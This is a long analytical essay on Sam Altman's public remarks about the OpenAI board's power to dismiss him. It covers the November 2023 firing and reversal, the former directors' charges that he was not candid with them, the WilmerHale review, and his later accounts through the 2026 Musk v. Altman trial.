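# Sam Altman on the OpenAI board's power to fire him, before and after November 2023

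## What Altman said about the board before November 2023, and how the firing was undone

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He and other technologists and investors founded it as a nonprofit in 2015, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the whole organisation, including its business arm. The board dismissed him on 17 November 2023, five months after he had publicly named its power to fire him as one of the checks on his own power. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving.

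Altman spoke about the board's power to fire him on 22 June 2023, in an onstage interview at the Bloomberg Technology Summit in San Francisco, which Bloomberg released as the video *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on the Future of AI* (2023). The journalist Emily Chang told him that he had an incredible amount of power and asked why anyone should trust him. "You shouldn't," he answered. Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman* has the fullest printed version of what he said next. "No one person should be trusted here," he said, adding that he had no super-voting shares. "The board can fire me. I think that's important." Analytics India Magazine's *Sam Altman Already Knew He was Going to Get Fired* also quotes him as saying that the board "over time, needs to be democratised to include all of humanity". The remark drew little attention. Bloomberg's written report of the interview, which ran in Government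 Technology as *Sam Altman Calls AI ‘Most Important Step Yet’ for Humans, Tech*, covered the dangers of AI and Altman's finances but did not mention the board.

Super-voting shares carry extra votes, so a founder who holds them can own a small part of a company and still choose its directors. Altman held neither super-voting nor ordinary shares in OpenAI. Robison (2023), in *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI*, reported from the same event that his only financial interest was "immaterial" and came through an old investment by Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator he used to run.

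### The structure he was pointing to

OpenAI began as a charity under American tax law and soon ran short of money. Its founders had announced pledges of $1 billion, of which only about $130 million arrived, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. In March 2019 OpenAI therefore created a "capped-profit" company beneath the nonprofit that outsiders could invest in. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that went to the nonprofit.

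When it announced the new company, OpenAI (2019) said that the nonprofit's board controlled it. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to OpenAI's charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake", and the agreement opened with a large warning box. The charter is OpenAI's statement of principles, and its central aim is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most intellectual work, should benefit everyone. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, has pointed out that the company's operating agreement contained the same duty to the mission.

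Under OpenAI's bylaws of January 2016, as The Economist describes them, a majority of the board could add or remove directors, whereas in an ordinary company the shareholders elect the directors and can vote them out. The board could also dismiss the chief executive, and it alone would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. That decision had financial consequences because Microsoft's licence covered only technology short of AGI. Microsoft had invested more than $10 billion and had no seat on the board.

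Before the firing, Microsoft's leaders spoke well of this arrangement. In a May 2023 interview quoted by GeekWire, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, rebutted a remark by Elon Musk, describing OpenAI as "controlled by a nonprofit board". On 10 November, a week before the firing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked a Paris audience whether they would have more confidence in technology from a nonprofit or from a company under the complete control of one human being, meaning Mark Zuckerberg's Meta.

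Six people sat on the board that November. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

The board shrank from nine members to six in 2023, according to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, which reconstructs the membership from tax filings and archived web pages. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, left early in the year over possible conflicts with his investments. Shivon Zilis resigned in March, and Will Hurd, a former congressman, left in July to run for president. The Economist dates the fall to six to 2022, but all three departures came in 2023. The remaining directors filled none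 of the three seats. At Davos in January 2024, Altman acknowledged, "We had known that our board had gotten too small" (Fortune, 2024).

Loeber thought the firing would have been less likely had even one of the three stayed. One more vote for Altman would not have blocked it, since four votes are a majority of six and also of seven, the size of the board on the day Altman spoke to Chang. He would have needed two more directors on his side to deny his four opponents a majority. But a seventh director might have changed someone's mind, and Loeber's broader point, that a board which shrinks quickly seldom stays balanced, does not depend on the vote count.

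### What the board could do, and what Altman said it should become

In 2016, years before the Bloomberg interview, Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI was looking for a way to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board. Louise Liebeskind's New Atlantis essay *Sam Altman Doesn’t Want To Be Your AI King* quotes this line, along with his admission that if he weren't one of the people building AI, he would wonder why they got to decide what happened to him.

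In February 2023, Altman described OpenAI's existing structure in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. The essay said that the nonprofit "can override any for-profit interests" and could cancel what the company owed its shareholders for the sake of safety. It also expressed hope that the governance of AGI would be "widely and fairly shared", with public consultation on major decisions, but offered no procedure for that.

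Altman (2023) gave his most exact account in May, when he listed five provisions to a US Senate subcommittee in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*. First, the nonprofit was the principal entity. Second, it fully controlled the for-profit subsidiary. Third, each director had a fiduciary duty (a legal obligation of loyalty) to the mission of safe and broadly beneficial AGI, and the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors". Fourth, a majority of the board was independent. Fifth, binding legal commitments capped profits. He added that Microsoft had no board seat and did not control OpenAI.

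In May, four of the seven directors worked outside OpenAI, but after Hurd left in July, only three of six did. OpenAI could still claim an independent majority, the fourth of those provisions, if independence meant holding no equity. Robison's report suggests that Altman understood it this way, since he had taken no stake in order to keep the majority independent. Under that definition, Altman himself counted as independent even though he was chief executive.

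In early June, in Abu Dhabi, Altman explained why OpenAI would not sell shares to the public. "The chance that we have to make a very strange decision someday is nontrivial," he said, and he did not want Wall Street to sue him over it (Shin, 2023, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public now*). He also said that having no equity kept him "non-conflicted". This is an argument for freeing OpenAI from its investors, but he did not draw the conclusion that, without shareholders to constrain him, the board was the only body inside the organisation that could stop him.

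Altman described the board's existing powers accurately. His statements matched OpenAI's published description of its structure, and in November 2023 the directors did roughly what he had said they could. But when he spoke about what the board should become, from the elected representatives of 2016 to the board of "all of humanity" in 2023, he was describing a body that did not exist. Over those seven years the directors went on picking their own colleagues. Liebeskind's essay, published in the summer of 2023, called the project a mixture of two incompatible parts, one open and democratic, the other closed and autocratic. In June 2023 the board belonged to the closed part, and the public had no more say over it than Microsoft did.

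### 17 to 22 November 2023

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner removed Altman as chief executive and as a director at a meeting to which they had not invited Brockman. Minutes later, at a second meeting, they removed Brockman as chairman and as a director. OpenAI (2023) announced Altman's removal the same day. According to the announcement, the board had concluded after a "deliberative review process" that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its work, but the board gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

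The directors had expected Brockman to stay on as an employee. He quit that afternoon, as TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal* reported. Microsoft had almost no warning. Axios, as relayed by Fortune (2023), reported that Nadella heard a minute before the news became public, while The Economist reported that he heard a few minutes before Altman did. DW's *Sam Altman* (2023) noted that Altman acknowledged his departure in a post on X. He wrote fondly of the work and his colleagues and did not contest the decision.

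In an interview at Davos two months later, Altman said that some of the directors called him on Saturday morning and talk of his return began. Investors were also pressing for his return, among other demands. Citing Bloomberg, Fortune (2023) wrote that by Sunday the board looked likely to reverse its decision and its members looked likely to lose their seats.

Altman went to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate and posted a photograph of himself holding a visitor's badge, saying he would never wear one again. Murati, whom the board had appointed to replace him two days earlier, was working to bring him back. The talks failed. The directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, and stood by the firing in a statement that cited Altman's behaviour and lack of transparency. The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith*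 described his weekend as a failed countercoup. Towards midnight, news came that Nadella had hired him to lead a new AI laboratory inside Microsoft.

On Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed an open letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated the two men and resigned. Microsoft offered to match the employees' pay. Murati's name was first on the letter. Sutskever also signed it, three days after voting for the dismissal, and wrote on X, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." These details come from *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was 'wild'* (Pringle, 2024). That evening, Nadella told Bloomberg that "surprises are bad" and that he wanted changes in how OpenAI was governed.

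Shear, who stayed in the job until Tuesday, threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence for the firing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Late on Tuesday night, already 22 November on the American east coast, the two sides reached an agreement. Altman returned as chief executive but not as a director, and Brockman came back with him. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors with backgrounds in business and government joined him. Altman posted that everything he had done over those days had been to keep the team and its mission together.

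### Why directors who still had the votes gave way

No rule required the board to back down. With Altman and Brockman gone it had four members, and after Sutskever changed sides the other three were still a majority. The investors, Microsoft and the staff could not vote them out. The three could have gone on governing OpenAI, though perhaps only a tenth of its employees would have stayed. Altman has never treated the vote to fire him as invalid. At Davos he said "this is the structure" and that the board "did have all of the power there".

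The order of events suggests that the employees' threat to resign, backed by Microsoft's offer to hire them, counted for most. Investors pushed all weekend for Altman's return, but on Sunday night the directors turned them down and hired Shear. Microsoft's offer and the employees' letter came after that. Microsoft made the threat by 700 people to resign believable by offering them jobs under Altman at the same pay. Anna Makanju, an OpenAI vice-president who sat beside Altman at Davos, credited the employees with his return, which is right but leaves out the role of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor.

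When the board fired Altman, the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the firing put that sale in doubt. At Davos, Altman took the employees' letter threatening to resign as proof of their devotion to the mission, because a mass resignation "would have torched everyone's equity", which for many of them was most of their wealth. The letter is weaker evidence of devotion than he suggested, because employees who cared only about the share price also had reason to sign it. Resigning would have destroyed the value of their shares, but threatening to resign was the most likely way to save it. If the board gave in, both Altman and the sale would be restored, and each new signature made it less likely that anyone would have to leave.

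Commentators disagreed about where the fault lay. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and a critic of the industry, wrote before the outcome was clear that it was a bad sign if a board could be overpowered so easily, whatever its reasons. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, an opinion piece, went further and called the nonprofit entirely beholden to capitalism. The Economist blamed the directors' "amateurish" execution for much of the pressure on them. The structural criticism implies that any board would have lost to a workforce with that much at stake, while The Economist's account implies that a board might have withstood the pressure if it had prepared Microsoft and told the staff what Altman had done.

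The five days in November cannot settle whether financial pressure or the board's silence undid the firing, because the directors faced that pressure while refusing to explain their reasons. The silence did hurt them, though. Shear had no obligation to Altman and had become interim CEO at the board's invitation, yet within two days he too was asking to see the evidence.

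## The former directors' case for firing him, and the replies to it

The board's published reason for firing Altman was that his lack of candour was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities", a line that Fan and Nguyen quote in a Harvard law journal. The argument is that outside directors learn what a company is doing largely from its chief executive. If they cannot rely on what he tells them, they cannot know whether the company is keeping to its mission, and their power to fire him is of little use because they will not know when to use it.

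Helen Toner made this case at length on the TED AI Show podcast in May 2024. She said that for years Altman had made the board's job very difficult by withholding information, misrepresenting events and "in some cases outright lying to the board". Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, reported her explanation that the board had waited so long because Altman always had an innocuous-sounding account of each incident. In the end, she said, all four directors who fired him "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". She denied that a technical breakthrough had frightened them.

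That month Toner and Tasha McCauley also wrote in The Economist that Altman's "long-standing patterns of behavior" had undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and of internal safety protocols. They argued that OpenAI was the company best placed to govern itself and had failed. They concluded that governments must regulate AI companies, because "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". One failure is weak evidence for such a general claim, especially since the directors' own mistakes contributed to the failure.

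Toner and McCauley repeated the charge under oath in May 2026, at the Oakland trial of Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit form. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern "related to his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Fortune, 2026). In video testimony, McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns", "repeated crisis events" and a toxic culture in which others copied Altman's dishonesty (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, made the legal argument that a nonprofit board cannot accept a chief executive who releases a model without a safety review and falsely tells others that it needed none, even if the model turns out to be safe. Schizer was Musk's paid expert, at $1,500 an hour, and he was assuming facts that Musk's lawyers still had to prove.

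### The incidents

Toner's best-known example is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which she said the directors learned about on Twitter. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, supported her at the trial, testifying that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis is not a neutral witness. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) noted that she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. But Altman appeared to accept their account in 2024, when he replied that ChatGPT had been a low-key research release of a model already available for months. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, a point-by-point online essay, supports him on OpenAI's low expectations. Employees reportedly ran a betting pool on the number of users in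 the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Nobody has produced a board rule that required advance notice. The episode is poor evidence of deceit, though directors who read about a launch on Twitter were clearly not being told much by their chief executive.

The second allegation concerns the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies and which Altman legally owned until 2024. Toner said he had not told the board about his ownership, while "constantly" describing himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI replied that putting the fund in his name had been the quickest way to start it, that the arrangement was always temporary, and that he had no personal investment or financial interest in the fund. The same online essay found no public statement in which Altman denied having any financial interest in OpenAI. He had correctly told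 the Senate that he had no equity, and in June 2023 he had acknowledged an "immaterial" indirect holding. These public statements don't show what he told the directors in private, and the directors have published no record of it. Even if OpenAI's account is right, they could not judge his independence for themselves without knowing about the fund.

Toner also said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. She gave no example on the podcast, but Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, described one in her biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025). Hagey wrote that in late 2022 Altman told the board that the deployment safety board, a panel OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft, had approved three new features of GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. This should be the easiest of the allegations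 to settle, since the panel's approvals would have left written records, but nobody has published them.

Around the same time, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India before the panel had approved it. The directors' complaint was that Altman did not tell them. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz wrote in an April 2026 New Yorker investigation that he briefed the board for many hours without mentioning the test. As McCauley left the meeting, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes the passage, including a remark by Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, that the matter was "kind of completely ignored". TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the test among the red flags that led to the firing. It is harder to prove that an omission was deliberate than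 that a statement was false, but this matters less for the directors' argument, because either way they found out about a skipped safety review by chance.

The last incident came when the directors were already talking seriously about dismissing Altman. In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that described the safety practices of Anthropic, a rival company, more favorably than OpenAI's. Altman was angry and, she said, "started lying to other board members" to push her off the board. The New York Times, citing people with knowledge of the conversations, reported that Altman told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner gone, and that McCauley called this "absolutely false" when they asked her. The Wall Street Journal's sources said, more mildly, that he had left a misleading impression of one director's view.

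If the Times account is right, this is the most serious item on the list, because a chief executive would have been misleading directors about one another to change who supervised him. But the public evidence is the word of Toner and of unnamed people, who may include Toner and McCauley themselves. The directors compared notes at the time but have never released them. Altman has said he significantly disagrees with Toner's recollection. Altman did have some support for removing her. Ilya Sutskever later testified that he had found the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" and had at one point favoured her departure.

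### Sutskever's memo and Murati's screenshots

Sutskever wrote the longest case against Altman. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, he testified that he had been sharing his concerns with the three outside directors, and that one of them, probably Adam D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He wrote a 52-page memo, which he began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He wanted the directors to fire Altman. He sent the memo only to those three, as a disappearing email, partly because he feared a leak. He thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear". He criticised Greg Brockman in a second memo.

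Sutskever had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he spent the year collecting evidence, but in the deposition he was more guarded and said that even "planning" was the wrong word, because removal had not been feasible. He was waiting for a board on which the majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and the departures of 2023 created one. This supports Loeber's view that the shrinking of the board made the firing more likely. It also means the timing depended on who was on the board as well as on what Altman had done.

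Most of the screenshots in the memo, perhaps all, came from Mira Murati, as did much of the narrative. The memo included a claim that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had heard this from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever did not check it with him. Sutskever had also not spoken to Jason Kwon, the executive whose legal opinion Altman had supposedly misreported. The memo suggested people the directors might interview, but Sutskever did not know whether anyone had interviewed them. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not approached the people he named, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

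The item about Kwon shows what the directors could have gained by checking. Altman had told Murati that OpenAI's legal department did not think GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, needed to go before the deployment safety board. According to Hagey, Murati asked Kwon, the company's top lawyer, who said he had told Altman no such thing. Sutskever admitted in 2025 that he did not know whether the model had gone before the safety board. The jury watched Murati's recorded deposition in May 2026, and Peters (2026) reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that she called Altman's statement false. The case against him on this point therefore no longer depends on Sutskever's retelling.

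Murati's broader complaint was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She said he was "creating chaos" and had undermined her in her job. Yet she also testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, because she feared "the company completely blowing up". Someone can find a chief executive deceptive and still believe that removing him overnight would do more damage. But the directors had appointed her to replace Altman, and much of their written evidence came from her, so her doubts were a sign that they had not prepared adequately for his removal.

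Sutskever's change of side was similar. He testified that he signed the employees' letter to try to keep OpenAI from being destroyed, and denied that he had worried about his own shares. The stake he kept was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial. This gives him a reason to want OpenAI to do well, which makes his testimony against its chief executive somewhat more credible. He never withdrew the accusations. In court he confirmed them and testified that such behaviour does not help a company reach any "grand goal", safe AGI among them.

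Over the weekend following Altman's firing, the remaining directors talked with Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever recalled that he opposed the idea and that the others were far more open to it, Toner most of all. The talks were very brief and ended because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. Altman's defenders see the talks as a reason to doubt Toner's motives, since she had just praised Anthropic in print. But the talks are weak evidence about why she voted to fire Altman, because Sutskever places them after the vote and did not know which side had proposed them.

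Hagey and Karen Hao, whose *Empire of AI* appeared in 2025, each interviewed more than 250 people, and both trace the firing to complaints that Sutskever and Murati took to the outside directors. Altman gave interviews to Hagey, but he and OpenAI declined to cooperate with Hao. Hagey is better on particular incidents, such as the GPT-4 features and the dinner party at which, she reports, a director first heard talk of the Startup Fund. Hao gives more attention to whether Altman was fit to lead a company to AGI. She reports that both Murati and Sutskever voiced unease about this, which is hard to reconcile with Murati's testimony that she wanted him to stay. Sutskever's deposition provides a small check on Hagey, who had not interviewed him. He confirmed her report that he had waited for a more favourable board, but rejected her statement that he had expected employees to cheer the firing,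 saying he had not expected them to feel strongly either way.

### The WilmerHale review and the new board's answer

After Altman's return, two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, formed a committee to examine the firing. In December 2023 they hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the former board. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 and announced at the same time that Altman would rejoin the board.

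WilmerHale found that the board fired Altman because trust between them had broken down. Worries about whether the products were safe or secure had not caused the decision, and neither had the speed of development, the company's finances or what it had told investors, customers and business partners. It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without warning the people most affected, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They had believed that removing him would ease the company's management problems and had not foreseen the upheaval. WilmerHale concluded that dismissing him was within their "broad discretion", but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor told reporters that the directors had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop (2024).

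Fortune (2024) took this to mean that the board was blameless and also that it should not have fired Altman. The second conclusion goes too far, because a board may have good reason to dismiss a chief executive whom it is not obliged to dismiss, and WilmerHale's published findings do not rule that out. In the material OpenAI released, the firm did not say whether Altman had lied to the directors. It did conclude that their announcement of 17 November "accurately recounted" their reasons. This is evidence that they were sincere, though they could still have been wrong about him.

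Toner and McCauley complained in their essay that OpenAI had given few specifics and had kept the report from employees, the press and the public. Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist that they did not accept the former directors' claims about events at OpenAI. They pointed out that the former board had asked them to serve and that their first step had been to commission an outside review, which rejected the idea that "any kind of ai safety concern" made it necessary to replace Altman. This is a serious answer, because the two men who backed Altman had been invited in by the former directors and had seen far more documents and testimony than the public has. D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman, was still on the board when Taylor announced that it had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's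 or Summers's independence.

On safety, though, Taylor and Summers answered a claim that the former directors had not made. Toner said that Altman's inaccurate reports left the board unable to tell how well OpenAI's safety processes worked, not that its products were dangerous. A board can have that problem even if the products are safe, so a finding that worries about product safety did not cause the firing does not answer her complaint.

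Only a summary of the WilmerHale review is public. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle*, a lawyer who advises boards said that publicising an internal investigation is generally not in a company's interest, and that boards favour such inquiries because attorney-client privilege protects the findings. But the secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to rely on the review, and later reporting has cast further doubt on it. Altman told the New Yorker's Farrow and Marantz he believed that every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing on the findings. A person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie". Some board members said that continuing doubts about the review might require another one. Mowshowitz reads the New Yorker's account as evidence that the inquiry looked mainly for crimes and was "mostly fake".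 OpenAI describes a broader inquiry into management and governance, and outsiders cannot tell which description is more accurate without the underlying findings. The dispute over the briefings weakens a 2024 argument in Altman's favour from *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, which counted the three directors who joined that March among those who had presumably read the report and kept him.

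### Second-hand evidence and an unexplained decision

The criticism that the directors relied on hearsay applies most strongly to Sutskever's memo. The outside directors had themselves come across the problems with the Startup Fund, the approvals for GPT-4, the test in India and the calls about McCauley, none of which depended on Murati's screenshots. But a case built on a pattern still depends on the strength of its incidents. Farrow and Marantz, who saw the memos, found no single conclusive piece of evidence in them. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes them as finding instead "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Several incidents with innocent explanations can together be strong evidence if they are independent of one another, but they are much weaker evidence if one aggrieved colleague supplied most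 of them. The directors could have checked how far that was true by interviewing the people Sutskever named.

Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. The directors believed that Altman misled people and played them off against each other, so a hearing would have given him time to do it again. That belief explains their speed and their secrecy before the vote, but not their silence afterwards. IAI's *We need to democratize AI* objected that four people had made a decision affecting everyone and had explained themselves only "in the vaguest of terms". McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman, meanwhile, were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

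At a meeting that weekend, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be contrary to its mission. Toner answered that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. Fortune (2023) reported that a lawyer had also warned her that she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign and the company collapsed. Her position was sound in principle under the structure Altman had described to the Senate, since the directors owed their duty to humanity rather than to the company's survival. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but his answer in November 2023 was "definitely" no. Toner was asking employees to accept the possible loss of their company over conduct that the board would not describe to them.

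## Altman's own account, from 2023 to 2026

Altman did not describe that conduct either. On 29 November 2023, the day he formally resumed his job, he told The Verge that he had needed a few minutes to "get over the ego and emotions" before he knew he wanted to come back. According to OODA Loop, he repeatedly declined to say why the board had fired him. Stanton, a senior editor at PC Gamer, complained that Altman dodged the question for the whole interview while hinting at big changes to the nonprofit board. Altman had one good reason to say little, because the new board was about to commission an outside review of the firing, but that reason no longer applied once the review ended in March 2024.

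A week later he spoke about the firing on the comedian Trevor Noah's podcast. Mollman (2023), in *Sam Altman says being fired as OpenAI CEO will help him*, reported that he was "still a little bit in shock". Unable to sleep on the first night, he had written himself a note asking what he could learn for the day when other people "blame me like I'm blaming the board right now". He meant people who might lose their jobs to AI. He called the empathy he had gained "a blessing in disguise". At this stage the lesson he drew was about what it is like to lose a job, and he still blamed the board.

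### Davos, January 2024

At Davos in 2024, the Bloomberg journalist Brad Stone reminded Altman of his June 2023 remark that the board could fire him. "The board did that," Altman replied. He then added a qualification, which Pringle printed as "It's important that I have an entity that confides", probably a mishearing of "can fire me". Altman continued, "that entity has got to have some accountability too", and called the lack of accountability "a clear issue with what happened".

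If that reading of the garbled phrase is right, Altman still thought that somebody should be able to fire him. He added a new condition, that the body with this power must also answer to someone, but he did not say to whom. He wanted to fill the board before looking at OpenAI's structure, and he allowed that the existing structure might be the right one. When Stone kept asking about the five days in November, Altman objected to spending the time on a "soap opera".

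Altman first apologized on 8 March 2024, when OpenAI announced that he would rejoin the board. He wrote on X that when he believed a former director was harming OpenAI, he should have handled the situation with "more grace and care". He did not name the director or describe his own actions.

### The Fridman interview

Altman's longest discussion of the board came later that month, in a nearly two-hour interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Sam Altman*). He called the firing the most painful professional experience of his life. He said the directors were "well-meaning people on the whole" who had made poor decisions under pressure.

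Seven minutes into the interview, Fridman asked whether the board had too much power before the firing. Altman said boards are supposed to have a lot of power, but in most companies they answer to shareholders. He said the directors of a nonprofit, unless someone writes other rules, "don't really answer to anyone but themselves". He saw some good in that, but he would like OpenAI's board to answer "to the world as a whole", as far as that was practical.

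Ten months earlier he had told the Senate that the board owed its duty to humanity, not to investors, and had presented this as a protection for the public. The two statements are compatible. Without shareholders, directors are free to put the mission first, but nobody can vote them out if they do it badly. In 2023 he had publicly stressed the directors' freedom, and after the firing he stressed their lack of accountability. His remedy was as vague as it had been in June 2023, when he wanted the board "democratised". He named no voters and no procedure for the world to hold a director to account.

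He also said that the old board had been too small and had too few experienced directors. As members left, he said, "we couldn't agree on who to add". Altman had a vote on that board, so he shared in the failure. Sutskever later testified that he had been waiting for a board less friendly to Altman, which suggests that agreement was hard because each new director might later decide whether Altman kept his job.

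Experienced directors would probably have handled the firing better, but experience helps much less with the former directors' main complaint, that Altman gave them inaccurate information.

Altman spoke openly about how he and the old board had chosen its new members. He had felt that he could not return without new directors, so the two sides looked for people whom both the executives and the old board would accept. They settled on Bret Taylor and Larry Summers "in the heat of the moment". The old board suggested Summers, while Altman thought he had proposed Taylor before that weekend. A couple of months after Altman gave this account, Taylor and Summers wrote in The Economist that the former board had asked them to serve. The board did ask them, but as part of a negotiation with Altman, whom it had just dismissed, and by his account he had suggested Taylor, who became chairman. Altman defended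 the process by saying that "you do that on the battlefield", where nobody has time to design a rigorous one. He said later directors would be chosen in groups for their mix of nonprofit, business and legal expertise.

More than an hour and a half into the conversation, Fridman asked whether Altman trusted himself with the power that would come from building AGI first. Altman said it was important that neither he nor anyone else have total control over OpenAI or over AGI. But he volunteered that the board's legal right to dismiss him "didn't quite work" when the directors used it, which he also considered a failure of governance. He thought he could defend everything he had done, but said the episode made it "harder for me to look you in the eye and say" that the board could simply fire him.

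This comes close to withdrawing the assurance he gave Emily Chang in June 2023, that people need not trust him because the board could remove him. He now conceded that a board had tried and failed. He said he at first accepted the decision as "the will of the board", though he thought it a very bad one. He added, "And then later, I clearly did fight it." He said he could explain why it was all right for him to fight, but he did not do so, and Fridman did not press him.

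The concession is also hard to reconcile with his remark at the start of the interview that directors answer to no one but themselves. If that were so, their decision should have stood. It was reversed within five days, so in practice the old board did have to answer to the people with the most money and the most work invested in OpenAI. Fridman suggested a kinder description, in which the people keep enough power to stop a board from becoming too strong, and Altman agreed that "balance of power is a good thing". But the employees and Microsoft are not the world as a whole, and many of them stood to lose a great deal if Altman did not return.

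In March 2024, Altman again rejected super-voting control. "Never have had it, never wanted it," he said, adding that he still did not want it "even after all this craziness". But he had just described surviving a removal without it, so his refusal was less reassuring than it had been before the firing. He also said that no company should be making these decisions and that governments needed to set the rules.

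### Two accounts from January 2025

Altman (2025) next wrote about the firing in *Reflections*, an essay on his blog. He recalled that the directors fired him by video call while he was in a hotel room in Las Vegas and published their announcement right after the call. He described the episode as "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included". He wrote that he wished he had done things differently and that he had learned the value of a board with "diverse viewpoints and broad experience".

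With "myself included", Altman for the first time counted himself among the people responsible for a failure of governance. But the failure he described in the Fridman interview was that the board could not enforce its decision, whereas in *Reflections* it was "the whole event", which a reader could easily take to mean the decision to fire him. The essay does not repeat his admission that the board's power had not worked in practice, or say what he wished he had done differently. In it, Altman thanks the people who built "a stronger system of governance". He also writes that none of "us" could get satisfactory answers about what had happened or why. That may well describe November 2023, but by the time he wrote it, Toner had publicly explained her reasons and he had the conclusions of the WilmerHale review.

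In a footnote, Altman thanked two outsiders, the investor Ron Conway and Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, who had worked "around the clock for days" and used their "vast networks". He was fairly confident that OpenAI would have fallen apart without them. At Davos, he and Anna Makanju had emphasised the loyalty of employees. The footnote shows that well-connected allies also worked for his return, though he does not say whom they called or what they asked for.

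Altman ends the essay by thanking Josh Tyrangiel for prompting it. Tyrangiel had interviewed him for Bloomberg, which published the conversation the same month. Altman was much angrier in the interview than in the essay. According to Quartz, he said that the departed directors had "really f—ed me and f—ed the company" and had left him to clean up their mess. He also accused a member of the old board of "leaking fake news to the press", without saying which reports were false. He was angriest about the Sunday of that weekend. He said the directors had kept telling him that his return was almost settled and had then appointed Emmett Shear, which he called "real deception".

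In *OpenAI #10*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the interview at length, rejects this. He argues that Altman and his allies had set the board impossible public deadlines, that the directors chose Shear because he was willing to help bring Altman back, and that they still intended Altman to return. The last claim is doubtful. Sutskever testified that the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend, so at least some of them were considering a future without Altman. But the interview supports Mowshowitz's claim that the board was under pressure. Altman told Bloomberg that he had first refused to return and then agreed "only if the whole board quits". This required the directors to agree to their own removal, so it is unsurprising that they took more than a day. Altman said he now wished he had taken "a different tack", although the demand had felt just at the time.

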